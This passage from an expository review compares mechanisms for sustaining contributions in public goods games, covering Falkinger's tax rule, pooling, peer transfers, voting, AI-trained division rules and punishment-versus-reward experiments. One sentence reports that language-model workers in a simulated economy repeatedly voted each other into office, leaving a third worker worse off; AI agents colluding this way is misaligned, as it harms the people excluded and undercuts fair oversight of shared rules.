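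Bracht and colleagues recruited 84 students at the University of Bristol and paired them for the whole session. Each pair played 20 rounds without any mechanism, then 20 more with Falkinger's rule at β = 1/3 (12 pairs), the rule at β = 9/19 (15 pairs) or mutual subsidies (15 pairs). Both values of β are below one half, so the game had a single equilibrium. All participants had a table showing what each number of kept points was worth.

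The table shows the average total contribution per pair. The efficient total is 40.

| Game | Equilibrium | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 | Rounds 11–15 | Rounds 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism, before β = 1/3 | 20 | 35.5 | 29.6 | 27.2 | 25.1 |
| Falkinger's rule, β = 1/3 | 30 | 38.4 | 30.9 | 30.4 | 29.0 |
| No mechanism, before β = 9/19 | 20 | 36.5 | 28.0 | 24.8 | 23.0 |
| Falkinger's rule, β = 9/19 | 38 | 52.2 | 47.1 | 42.8 | 39.0 |
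| No mechanism, before subsidies | 20 | 35.7 | 30.5 | 29.2 | 24.4 |
| Mutual subsidies | 40 | 37.1 | 34.1 | 31.8 | 31.7 |

By the last five rounds, contributions under Falkinger's rule were within about one point of the equilibrium at both rates, while those under mutual subsidies were more than 8 points below it. Averaged over all 20 rounds, pairs gave 45.3 points under Falkinger's rule at β = 9/19, 32.2 at β = 1/3, and 33.7 under mutual subsidies. The last two figures do not differ significantly.

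Contributions may have jumped at the start of the second half partly because people made a fresh start, much as the borrowing groups in Sierra Leone repaid more reliably when a new loan began. All pairs first played without a mechanism, and their contributions began at about 36 points and then fell. At β = 1/3, contributions rose from 25 points at the end of the first half to 38 at the start of the second, only slightly above where they had begun. No pairs played 40 rounds without a mechanism, so the experiment cannot separate a fresh start from the effect of the rule. However, the 52 points at β = 9/19 are too high for a fresh start alone to explain.

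Comparing the last five rounds of each half avoids much of this problem. Mutual subsidies raised contributions by 7.3 points, against a predicted 20. Falkinger's rule raised them by 15.9 points at β = 9/19, against a predicted 18, but by only 3.9 points at β = 1/3, against a predicted 10. The final level at β = 1/3 was close to the equilibrium partly because the same pairs were still contributing 5 points more than the equilibrium at the end of the first half. At this lower rate, the equilibrium prediction is accurate for the level of contributions but overstates the effect of introducing the rule.

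Bracht and colleagues found a significant difference for the lower rate in the last ten rounds but not in the first ten, and for mutual subsidies only in the last five. Their test treats every round of every pair as a separate observation, although a pair's contributions in one round depend on what happened in the round before, so their confidence intervals are too narrow. The effect of the higher rate, at 16 to 19 points in every block of five rounds, is large enough to remain significant despite this.

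### Why the subsidies did less

Bracht and colleagues found that players offered far smaller subsidies than the 50% required in equilibrium, averaging 18.5% in the first ten rounds and 17.3% in the last ten. They suggest that a weak incentive may be worse than a strong one, because it undermines people's own willingness to cooperate while giving them little other reason to do so. Other research on this "crowding out" finds that rules imposed from outside can erode cooperation that people had sustained by themselves.

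The data do not fit this explanation very well. If both players offer 17.3%, a self-interested pair would contribute about 24 points in total. The pairs gave about 32, which is about 8 points more. At the end of the first half, they gave 24, only 4 points above the self-interested level of 20. The subsidies therefore do not seem to have destroyed whatever made people give more than their own interest required. The small offers alone explain why contributions stayed below 40, and players had little reason to offer more.

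Complexity probably mattered as well. According to an earlier version of the study, participants found the subsidy game harder to understand, and Bracht and colleagues think more rounds might have helped.

They also offer a technical reason for the accuracy of Falkinger's rule. In a supermodular game, when one player chooses a higher number, higher numbers become more attractive to the others, and many kinds of trial-and-error learning lead to an equilibrium. *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?* (Chen and Gazzale, 2004) tested this with a game from research on externalities. Play converged significantly better in games that were supermodular or nearly so than in games that were far from supermodular.

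The game under Falkinger's rule is supermodular only when β is at least 1. Below that, a player's best contribution falls when the partner gives more. Bracht and colleagues nevertheless call the game "near supermodular". Pairs at β = 1/3 were further from the threshold than those at 9/19, yet they settled faster.

A simpler explanation for the difference in speed is that players lose less by giving too much when the tax rate is higher. A player who gives 10 points more than the best reply loses 5 points in the plain game, 2.2 points at β = 1/3 and 1.4 points at β = 9/19, because the partner's tax refunds part of the excess. At the experiment's exchange rate of 12.5 pence per 100 points, a loss of 1.4 points was worth less than a fifth of a penny per round.

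The possible gains were also small. A player earns 140 points per round in the equilibrium without a mechanism and 145 at the efficient level, a difference of about 0.6 pence. In the first rounds at β = 9/19, pairs gave so much more than 40 points that they probably earned slightly less than they had at the start of the first half. By the end, a pair that split its contributions equally would have earned about 3.6 points more per player than without the rule. Participants have a stronger reason to care in the four-player game that Falkinger and colleagues used, where the rule could raise payoffs by 25%.

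### What the rule requires

The designer can work out a good rate from the size of the group alone, but running the scheme also requires observing what each player contributes, since the tax and the subsidy depend on it. A laboratory computer records contributions without error. A village that maintains a water system could easily record cash payments, but would find it harder to measure how carefully each household did its share of the repairs.

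Equal-split pooling needs a record of payoffs instead of contributions. In the linear game, either record is enough. In the game with diminishing private value, pooling payoffs would have an advantage over Falkinger's rule, because each player's best contribution would not depend on what the others give. With a pooled share p, that contribution is again 10/(1 − β), where β is p(n − 1)/n. Complete pooling would therefore lead each member of a pair to contribute exactly 20, with no coordination problem. However, the pool would have to include the value that each player gets from private spending. The experimenters knew this value because they had written the formula for it, but a tax office can see what people earn and not how much they enjoy what they buy. Falkinger's rule does not require that knowledge.

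The scheme also requires the power to levy the tax. The transfers sum to zero, so whenever contributions differ, some players lose money by taking part. If those players could leave the scheme and still use the public good, the lowest contributors would leave first. The average contribution among the remaining members would rise, and the next-lowest contributors would then have to pay. In the Bristol experiment nobody could leave, and at β = 9/19 a player who contributed nothing when their partner contributed 20 points paid about 9.5 points that round.

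## Shares set by the players or by a trained system

Falkinger's rule applies one fixed rate to everyone, but other schemes do not fix the size of the reward in advance. In some, the players decide who receives what, and in others a neural network sets the shares after training on the behaviour and votes of earlier players.

### Moving points between the other two players

Sausgruber and Tyran gave each member of a three-person group 20 points per round. Every contributed point returned 0.5 points to each member, including the contributor. After seeing the contributions, each player could take up to 6 points from one of the other two and give them to the other. Players could not move points to or from themselves, so their transfers never changed their own earnings. A player could gain or lose at most 12 points per round from the transfers, 6 from each of the other two players' decisions.

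All groups first played five rounds without transfers, in which contributions started at about half of the endowment and fell. Sixteen groups then played five rounds with transfers and contributed 15.1 points on average, while five groups continued without them and contributed 4.5. At those levels, the average player earned about 27.6 points per round with transfers and 22.3 without.

Players used the transfer option in 166 of 240 possible cases. The points went to the higher contributor in 71.7% of these cases and to the lower one in 15.1%, and in the rest the two had contributed the same amount. For each point that a player contributed above the average of the other two, their net gain from transfers rose by about 0.67 points. This slope plays the same role as β in Falkinger's rule, and in this game β has to exceed 0.5 for contributing to raise a player's own payoff. The players therefore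 created an incentive of roughly the right size without anyone setting a rate.

The control condition had only five groups, so the figure of 4.5 points is imprecise, but the gap between the two conditions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). Five rounds are too few to show whether the effect lasts.

In another 20 groups, players voted on whether to allow transfers in the second half. The option won 73.3% of the individual votes and a majority in 17 groups. These groups contributed about as much as groups given the option without a vote, so voting itself does not seem to have changed behaviour.

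### Why transfers work when nothing is at stake

A self-interested player in this game is indifferent between rewarding contributors and not rewarding them, so any pattern of transfers is compatible with equilibrium. A player's best contribution depends on which pattern they expect.

Suppose everyone expects the others to move the full 6 points from the lower contributor to the higher one whenever contributions differ. If all three contribute 20 points, each earns 30. A player who contributes nothing instead has 40 before transfers, but the other two players' decisions each take away 6 points, leaving 28. If all three contribute the same smaller amount, anyone who adds one point loses 0.5 points from the contribution and gains 12 from transfers. Full contribution is then an equilibrium, and contributions tend to rise towards it.

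A free rider among two full contributors gains 10 points, so full contribution is an equilibrium only if each contributor can take at least 5 points from the free rider. With a limit of 4, the free rider would end with 32 points and the equilibrium would disappear.

If players expected random transfers, however, contributing nothing would be best. The scheme works because most people favour contributors when doing so costs them nothing. Other experiments show that many people will even pay to punish free riders, so a weak preference for fairness should be enough here, including in the last round, when transfers still cost nothing.

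### Dividing the pot or taxing payoffs

In the Copenhagen experiment, the pot paid everyone equally and the transfers came afterwards. A group can instead change how it divides the pot. The two approaches look alike, because any division has the same result as an equal division followed by transfers. If a player contributes c and the group contributes C in total, dividing the pot in proportion to contributions gives the player rc instead of rC/n. The difference is:

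r × (c − C/n)

Equal-split pooling gives the same expression, with the pooled share p in place of r. Proportional division creates a stronger incentive to contribute than complete pooling because r is above 1 and p cannot exceed 1. Under proportional division, the return on contributing is r − 1, whatever the group size. With r = 3 and 100 players, that is 2 tokens per token contributed, compared with 0.02 under complete pooling.

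Unlike a tax, division cannot redistribute the tokens that players kept, so a free rider always ends with at least their endowment, and if nobody contributes there is nothing to divide. It also requires a good that can be divided unequally. A village can divide a harvest by contribution, but a flood wall protects everyone behind it equally, so only a tax or a payment can treat contributors and free riders differently.

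### Players who divide the pot for each other

Falvey, Lane and Luckraz (2022), in *On a mechanism that improves efficiency and reduces inequality*, studied a division rule they call the Galbraith Mechanism (GM). The economist John Kenneth Galbraith described a bank in the 1920s where each officer proposed how to share a bonus pool among the other officers. In the experiment, three players contributed to a pot, and then each divided a third of it between the other two.

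Not letting players set their own shares removes an obvious conflict of interest. Falvey and colleagues cite experiments in which a team leader divided the output among all members, including the leader. Output rose, but some leaders' self-interest kept it below the maximum.

The rule also means that a lone contributor can get back at most two thirds of the pot, because they must give the remaining third to the other players. Starting to contribute can therefore be profitable only if r is above 1.5, compared with 3 under an equal division among three players.

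Falvey and colleagues tested the rule with 324 students at two Chinese universities. Each group had a rich, a middle and a poor player, with endowments of 12, 8 and 4 tokens in some sessions and 14, 8 and 2 in others. The computer formed new groups and assigned the roles at random every round. In most sessions, participants played five rounds with equal division and then ten under GM with r at 1.2, 1.6, 1.8 or 2.2. Control sessions kept equal division with r = 2.2, so the pot was less productive in most GM sessions than in the controls.

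GM still raised contributions at every value of r. The average endowment was 8 tokens, and players contributed 4.1 tokens more than the control group at r = 2.2, 3.6 more at 1.8, 2.2 more at 1.6 and 1.4 more at 1.2. The next table shows the percentage of their endowment that players contributed in the last round of the more unequal sessions:

| Rule | Poor (2 tokens) | Middle (8 tokens) | Rich (14 tokens) |
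|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division, r = 2.2 | 21 | 18 | 13 |
| GM, r = 1.2 | 96 | 50 | 24 |
| GM, r = 1.6 | 96 | 45 | 39 |
| GM, r = 1.8 | 100 | 78 | 56 |
| GM, r = 2.2 | 100 | 99 | 91 |

Inequality fell as contributions rose. Compared with equal division, GM reduced the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all incomes are equal, by 0.10 at r = 2.2 and by 0.05 to 0.06 at 1.6 and 1.8. It made no significant difference at 1.2. At r = 2.2, players under GM who started with 2, 8 and 14 tokens ended a round with 14.2, 15.5 and 16.9 on average. Under equal division, the contributions in the experiment imply about 5, 10 and 15, so the poorest players gained most from GM and the richest did not lose. The paper prints lower figures for equal division, but they are identical to its figures for GM at r = 1.2 and do not fit the contributions.

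### How rich and poor players judge a contribution

When endowments differ, a fair share could plausibly depend on either the amount a player contributes or the fraction of their endowment they contribute. Suppose the middle player contributes 4 of 8 tokens and the poor player 2 of 2. The poor player then deserves a third of what the rich player can hand out if shares follow the amount, but two thirds if they follow the fraction.

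Falvey and colleagues estimated how strongly allocations followed each standard:

| Role of the player who allocates | Weight on the amount | Weight on the fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Middle | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Poor | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Each player favoured the standard that suits people in their own position, even though the allocation could not affect their earnings that round. Because roles were assigned at random every round, the difference in the standards they favoured comes from their positions rather than their personal characteristics.

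This disagreement explains why rich players held back. If all three players contribute everything and judge each other by the fraction of their endowment they gave, each receives a third of the pot. With endowments of 14, 8 and 2, that share is 8r tokens, which exceeds the rich player's contribution of 14 only if r is above 1.75. In the experiment, contributing everything was the most profitable choice for the poor player at every value of r, but for the rich player only at 1.8 and 2.2.

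Rotating roles and anonymous groups also protected the mechanism from favouritism. In a fixed team, two members could agree to give each other their whole allocation, leaving the third with nothing and no reason to contribute. Falvey and colleagues acknowledge that personal relations might affect allocations in real teams, but their experiment cannot show how much.

### Voting on the division

A group can also vote on a single rule for sharing the pot. Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026), in *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, ran an online experiment with 76 groups of five. In each of 25 rounds, players received 10 units, and the experimenters doubled the players' contributions. In three of the four conditions, players could vote to give the pot to those who had contributed at least the average, to those who had contributed no more than the average, or to everyone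 equally, or they could abstain.

These voters had a stake in the result, unlike the players in the previous two experiments. High contributors gain from the first option and low contributors from the second, so a majority of free riders could vote to give themselves the whole pot. In earlier simulations by Salahshour and colleagues, free voting could lead either to a cooperative population or to one that rewarded low contributors, depending on the starting conditions.

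The experiment varied the price of a vote. The last column adds what players kept to what they received from the pot, minus the cost of voting:

| Condition | Average contribution | Abstentions | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division, no vote | 3.9 | | 13.9 |
| Voting is free | 7.0 | 2% | 17.0 |
| A vote costs 1 unit | 6.4 | 27% | 15.7 |
| A vote costs 3 units | 5.1 | 40% | 13.4 |

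With free voting, contributions rose over the 25 rounds instead of falling. When a vote cost 3 units, people still contributed more than under equal division but earned slightly less because of the fees.

Higher prices made people stop voting, but did not make voters favour low contributors. At a price of 3, abstainers received 1.84 units more than voters in the same group and round, and abstention rose more in the next round when this advantage was larger. This is second-order free riding, in which people benefit from an incentive scheme without helping to maintain it. In a survey afterwards, participants who had faced the highest price underreported how often they had abstained.

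No group played under an imposed rule that rewarded high contributors. Salahshour and colleagues note that the experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of voting from the effect of the rules people voted for.

### Training a rule to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used machine learning to search a much larger set of ways to divide the pot than the three voting options above. Groups of four played ten rounds with r = 1.6. One player, the "head", received 10 coins per round, and the other three, the "tail", each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group.

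They began with three rules that correspond to familiar political positions:

- strict egalitarian, which divides the pot equally
- libertarian, which pays each player 1.6 times their own contribution
- liberal egalitarian, which divides the pot in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that each player contributed

Suppose the head contributes 5 of 10 coins and each tail player contributes all 4 of theirs. The pot then holds 27.2 coins:

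| Rule | Head receives | Each tail player receives | Head ends with | Each tail player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a weakness. Contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule, which is the ordinary public goods game. They rose under the libertarian rule, but that rule preserves the head's advantage. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players learned to contribute, while the head's contributions stayed flat when the tail had only 2 or 4 coins. In the example, the head ended with 8.9 coins and would have done better by keeping all 10.

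To search for a better rule, Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate people, using records of several thousand earlier games. They then trained another network to divide the pot among these simulated players, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error to increase a reward. The reward was the number of votes the rule won against a rival. They tested the result on new people, added the new data and repeated the process.

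In the tests, people played ten rounds under the trained rule and ten under one of the three others, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. Nobody told them how either rule worked. The trained rule won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian. The last margin was small and depended on the endowments. When all players had 10 coins, the trained rule won 64.5%, but when the tail players had only 2, it won 47.4%, which is not reliably different from an even split.

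Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the trained rule rewards players for the fraction of their endowment that they contribute, but it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of it. It therefore penalises free riders by withholding their share, without a fine. Koster and colleagues gave the network no memory of earlier rounds, which makes the rule simple enough to describe in words.

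Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the pot, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. New groups preferred the trained system's rule to these human referees by 62.4% to 37.6%. The referees responded less to players' contributions than the rule did. They rarely gave the head player a very low share, and they rewarded tail players too little for contributing a large part of their small endowments.

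### Why training on rational players failed

Koster and colleagues also trained a version without any human data. Its simulated players tried to maximise their own earnings, and only their votes followed the pattern the researchers had found in people. When 736 people compared the two versions, 57.2% preferred the one trained on human behaviour.

The version trained on rational players paid most of the pot to the tail whenever endowments were unequal, which looks like a good way to win votes because three of the four voters are in the tail. With real people, the head soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the tail. When endowments were equal, the two versions did about equally well.

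The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), suggests a likely reason for the mismatch. The rational players knew the rule exactly and adjusted their contributions each round to raise their earnings. They would keep contributing as long as one more coin brought back even slightly more than a coin, however small their total share. Real people had to infer the rule from their results, and could most easily see that they put in a lot and got little back. Koster and colleagues did not test this explanation.

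Training a system does not always require players modelled on people. In *The Good Shepherd* (2022), researchers trained a system on simulated players who learned and adapted to its rule during each game. When 236 groups of people then played with such rules, the system performed much as it had in simulation.

### Later work on trained rules

Koster and colleagues had to find the strongest existing rule before they could train their own against it. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) removed the need for this search in *HCMD-zero*. Groups of people played the same game twice under the same rule, which was random at first, and voted for the game they preferred. The two games differed only because people behaved differently, but the votes still showed which outcomes people liked. The researchers used the votes to improve the rule and repeated the process seven times.

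The final rule was similar to the earlier one but needed only about a quarter as many games. It became stricter with free riders during training. When the tail players each had 8 coins and contributed 2, a head player who contributed nothing received about 17% of the pot after the fourth cycle and 6% after the seventh. The rule won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, with a p-value just under 0.06, so the evidence that people prefer it is weaker than the evidence for its predecessor.

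Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review this line of work in *Deep mechanism design* and describe a circular problem in which designers need a good model of how people will behave under a new rule, but can observe that behaviour only once the rule exists. Repeated cycles of data collection help, but they expose people to unfinished rules. They also warn that players who know their behaviour will train the system might act strategically to influence it. They regard the research as a proof of concept, and note that voting on outcomes leaves out the discussion and representation that real democracies rely on.

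A related experiment, reported in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, replaced the pot with a common resource that has to last. A trained system decided how much of the resource to offer each player. Players earned more, with less inequality, and fewer dropped out of the exchange than under equal or proportional offers. The system divided the resource more equally when there was more of it. Simulations in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) suggest that equal shares can weaken the incentive to contribute and that proportional shares can make an early advantage last.

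A system not trained for the task may divide things very differently. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) had 20 language models distribute tasks among simulated recipients. Most prioritised total output, even when this led to severe inequality, and small changes, such as limiting the length of their answers, altered their allocations.

### Trained and elected tax planners

Researchers have also trained systems to tax payoffs after they are earned. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the AI Economist, in which simulated workers earn income by gathering materials and building houses. A planner taxes their income and pays the proceeds back in equal amounts, much like equal-split pooling with a rate that depends on income. The planner learned to set tax brackets that maximise productivity multiplied by equality.

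The AI Economist taxes income from work rather than uncontributed tokens, so its tax can discourage the work that creates wealth. Its planner still set rates above 50% at every income level, and up to 80% for lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that voters would accept such a schedule.

In *LLM Economist* (2025), simulated workers run by language models elect the tax planner every year. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly voted each other into office, leaving the third about 25% worse off. Koster and colleagues see a similar risk in their own method, because a rule that maximises votes can favour a majority at a minority's expense. They suggest adding protection for minorities to the training objective.

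## Punishment and reward compared with redistribution

Researchers studying how to sustain contributions have mostly looked at fines and bonuses rather than redistribution. A contributed token returns only r/n to its owner, so each of these schemes has to offset a loss of 1 − r/n, which is 0.4 tokens with five players and r = 3. The schemes differ in what the incentive costs and in whether anyone has a reason to provide it.

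### Closing the same gap

Under peer punishment, players see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce the earnings of anyone they choose. Under pool punishment, players fund an institution that fines free riders, as villagers might pay for a water inspector. Rewards can likewise be gifts from individual players or bonuses from a common fund.

If every free rider loses a fine f, the return on contributing becomes r/n − 1 + f. A bonus of f for every contributor has the same effect. In the five-player example, the fine or bonus has to exceed 0.4 for contributing to be profitable. Under peer punishment, the fine is the total a free rider expects to lose, so each of the four groupmates has to deduct just over 0.1.

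The figure for the bonus holds only if the recipients do not pay for it. If the five players split the cost equally, each contributor pays a fifth of their own bonus, so the bonus has to exceed 0.5. This threshold is the same as the smallest effective pooled share, because a bonus that the group funds equally makes the same transfers as equal-split pooling.

The table compares the three schemes at these minimum sizes:

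| | Fine of 0.4 | Bonus of 0.4 | Pooled share of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody contributes | 2.0 tokens in fines, plus the cost of imposing them | nothing | no net transfer |
| If four of five contribute | 0.4 in fines, plus the cost of imposing them | 1.6 in bonuses | 0.4 moves from the free rider to the others |
| If everyone contributes | nothing, unless an institution has standing costs | 2.0 in bonuses | no net transfer |
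| Someone must observe | contributions | contributions | payoffs |
| Who pays | free riders and punishers | whoever gives the bonus | players who earned more than average |
| Effect on wealth | destroys it | moves it | moves it |

Fines are expensive when few players cooperate and cost almost nothing when most do. In many experiments, a punisher pays one token to take three from the target. At that price, fining all five free riders would destroy 2.67 of their 5 tokens, but once everyone contributes, the threat of a fine is enough to keep them contributing. Bonuses cost nothing until someone earns one, and they cost the most when everyone does. Pooling costs little whether cooperation is rare or common, and its net transfer peaks at 0.6 tokens, when two or three players contribute.

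In the table, as in most experiments, the money from fines is lost. If the group shared it out instead, the fine would become a tax on free riders, and only the cost of collecting it would be lost.

Fines can also reverse a free rider's one-token lead over the contributors in their group, whereas pooling payoffs and splitting them equally only shrinks it. A fine of more than one token puts the free rider behind any contributor who did not help impose it. A contributor who imposes the whole fine alone, spending one token for every three taken, needs a fine of 1.5 tokens to draw level with the free rider.

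### Who does the punishing

Punishment lowers the punisher's own payoff and benefits the whole group, so it is itself a public good. Players who contribute but leave the punishing to others are second-order free riders, like the people who abstained when voting cost money.

*Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment* (Wang, Chen and Szolnoki, 2025) models a large population of free riders, contributors who never punish, and contributors who punish every free rider in their group. In a group with free riders, a punisher earns less than a non-punishing contributor. The difference is the cost of punishing one free rider times the number of free riders, so the two earn the same if there are none.

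For contributions to last, the share of punishers in a population of contributors must be above:

(1 − r/n) / [(n − 1) × fine per punisher]

With n = 5 and r = 3, the share of the population that has to punish is 0.1 divided by the fine. Half of the population has to punish if each punisher takes 0.2 tokens from a free rider, and everyone has to if each takes 0.1.

Nothing keeps the share of punishers above this level. While everyone contributes, punishers do no better than other contributors, so in a finite population their share can drift down by chance until free riding pays again. Once free riders have taken over, punishment cannot bring contributions back, because a lone punisher in a group of free riders loses 0.4 by contributing and then pays to punish four people. Free riding by everyone is therefore stable in the model whatever the size of the fine.

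*Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* addresses this problem in small populations by letting the multiplier depend on who is in the group. Punishers become more common if groups consisting only of punishers get a higher return, but this amounts to rewarding people for punishing.

Pool punishment makes second-order free riders easier to spot, because players pay the institution whether or not anyone has free ridden. The drawback is that the group keeps paying even when there is no one to punish. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, cite evidence that people prefer informal punishment by peers when a formal system is costly to run.

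No player has to enforce equal-split pooling, so players cannot free-ride on others' enforcement. That problem arises only if players can refuse to pay into the pool or hide part of their earnings from it.

### Punishment in the laboratory

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter 1999, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2000) reports the best-known experiment on peer punishment. The experiment put 112 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per period. Each contributed token returned 0.4 to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 on it. All participants played ten periods with punishment and ten without, and the order varied. Some groups stayed together, and others changed at random every period.

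In the periods with punishment, participants saw what each groupmate had contributed and could assign up to ten points to each of them. One point reduced the target's earnings by 10%. It cost the sender 1 token to assign one point, 4 tokens to assign three and 30 tokens to assign ten. Self-interested players would never spend anything on this, at least in the last period, and should therefore contribute nothing. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens:

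| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, all periods | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last period | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Changing groups, all periods | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last period | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the last period with punishment, 82.5% of the participants in fixed groups contributed everything, whereas 53% of the same people contributed nothing without punishment. Fehr and Gächter also ran two sessions in which nobody met the same person twice, so punishers could not expect a later benefit. Contributions in these sessions did not differ significantly from those in the changing groups.

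The size of the punishment helps to explain why fixed groups did better. Fehr and Gächter estimate that for each token a player fell below the others' average, the player received 0.42 more punishment points in fixed groups and 0.24 more in changing ones. For a player near the average, those points meant a loss of roughly 1.3 tokens in fixed groups and 0.65 in changing ones, compared with the 0.6 tokens saved by not contributing. Fixed groups therefore punished about twice as hard as needed to outweigh that gain and moved close to full contribution, while changing groups punished barely enough and their contributions stayed in the middle of the range.

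In fixed groups, 89% of people who were punished after contributing less than their full endowment raised their contribution in the next period, by 4.6 tokens on average.

Although punishment raised contributions, participants earned about 40% less with it than without it in the first period, because they punished heavily. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth period, and changing groups only from the ninth. By the last period, the gains were about 20% for fixed groups and 10% for changing groups.

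Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit compared punishment with a much cheaper intervention. After ten ordinary rounds, some of their 404 students in Auckland could punish each other, while others heard the experimenter read out a message urging everyone to contribute all their tokens. If everyone in a group contributed everything, each member earned NZ$1 per round. The table shows average earnings in fixed groups:

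| | Punishment | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more rounds, average | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Twenty more rounds, average | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Twenty more rounds, last round | 0.75 | 0.62 |

In the shorter experiment, groups with no intervention averaged 0.68, so punishment did not raise earnings. The message worked immediately but its effect faded, while the benefits of punishment took time to appear. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit accept an earlier experiment's finding that punishment is clearly beneficial over 50 rounds. The measured benefit of punishment therefore depends partly on how long the experiment lasts.

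### Rewards and punishment in one design

In *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007) tested punishment and reward under the same conditions. They put 144 students at Indiana University into 36 fixed groups of four. Every student had six tokens in each round. A token was worth 10 cents to a student who kept it, or 5 cents to every member of the group if contributed. After ten ordinary rounds, most groups played ten more in which each student received another six tokens and could keep them or spend them on the others.

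Nine groups could use these tokens to punish, nine to reward and nine to do both. A token spent on punishment took 10 cents from the target, and one spent on a reward gave the target 10 cents. The other nine groups continued without either option and received a flat 60 cents per round instead. The averages below follow from the group data that Sefton and colleagues published:

| Option in rounds 11–20 | Tokens contributed, average | Tokens contributed, last round | Earnings per player and round |
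|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 43% | 31% | 146 cents |
| Punishment | 59% | 51% | 125 cents |
| Reward | 59% | 20% | 156 cents |
| Both | 73% | 64% | 156 cents |

Punishment and reward raised average contributions by the same amount. Players earned less with punishment than with no incentive, and more with reward until contributions collapsed near the end. Much of this is uncertain because each condition had only nine groups. Over the ten rounds, only groups with both punishment and reward contributed significantly more than groups with neither, at the 5% level.

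Rewards failed because people almost stopped giving them. Students spent 41% of their extra tokens on rewards at first but only 3% in the last round, which is less than 0.2 tokens each. They lost 0.5 tokens for each token they contributed, so rewards no longer came close to making up the loss. Spending on punishment fell only by about half, from 31% to 16%. Punishment is also needed less often as it succeeds, whereas people who contribute in the hope of a reward have to receive one.

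A one-for-one reward only moves money between players, and Sefton and colleagues call it a "pure redistribution of earnings". Students who contributed more also tended to give more rewards, so the contributors were largely paying each other while the free riders kept their tokens. Equal-split pooling and Falkinger's rule instead take money from the free riders.

Sausgruber and Tyran's experiment, in which players moved points between the other two members of their group, supports this explanation. Players gave up nothing by favouring a contributor, and contributions held up, although only for five rounds. Transfers left the group's total unchanged in both experiments, so the results probably depended on whether the person who decided on a transfer also had to pay for it.

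Rewards can last longer when they are worth more to the recipient than they cost the giver. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* reports that Vyrastekova and van Soest found such rewards effective, but not rewards that merely transferred cash. Their experiment and Sefton and colleagues' both kept rewards anonymous, so nobody could build a reputation for generosity.

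Rand and colleagues (2009) used longer games with fixed partners. *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation* reports that 192 students from the Boston area played up to 50 rounds in groups of four in their study, with punishment, reward, both or neither after each round. Rand and colleagues concluded that rewards sustained contributions as well as punishment did and led to higher earnings. Each reward was worth three times what it cost, so part of the extra earnings came from the rewards themselves. Redistribution cannot add to the group's total in this way.

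The effect of punishment also depends on its price. Sefton and colleagues report that in later work by Fehr and Gächter, contributions gradually fell when a punisher had to spend as much as the target lost, and rose to nearly 100% when the target lost three times as much. With one-for-one punishment, a contributor's own punishing can never close the earnings gap with a free rider.

Incentives can also come from outside the group. In *Which is the ideal sanction for cooperation?*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2018) let third parties punish, reward or do both in a public goods game with 280 students. Cooperation rose most when third parties could do both, as it did in the Indiana experiment.

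In *The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game*, Dong, Zhang and Tao (2016) summarise experiments in which institutional punishment curbed free riding more than institutional reward did. They found that self-interest and the behaviour of others explained how people changed their contributions from round to round. On average, people did not react to having received a reward or a punishment. This favours the view that incentives work by changing the return on contributing, as redistribution does.

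### Punishment aimed at contributors

Peer punishment lets players choose their targets, and some choose contributors. What matters for the incentive is the difference between the two expected fines:

return on contributing = r/n − 1 + (expected fine for a free rider) − (expected fine for a contributor)

If contributors in the five-player example expect to lose 0.2 tokens to punishers, free riders have to expect a loss of more than 0.6.

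In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, participants who contributed more than average were sometimes punished, though much less than low contributors. Questionnaire responses suggested several reasons, including mistakes, a wish to earn more than others, and revenge. Punished free riders sometimes blamed the high contributors and retaliated in the next period against whoever contributed most, without knowing whether that person had punished them.

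Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same kind of experiment with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world and found that "antisocial" punishment, in which people punish high contributors, varies widely between societies. In some places, people punished only low contributors. In others, they punished high contributors just as much, which could remove the benefit of punishment altogether. Antisocial punishment was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak.

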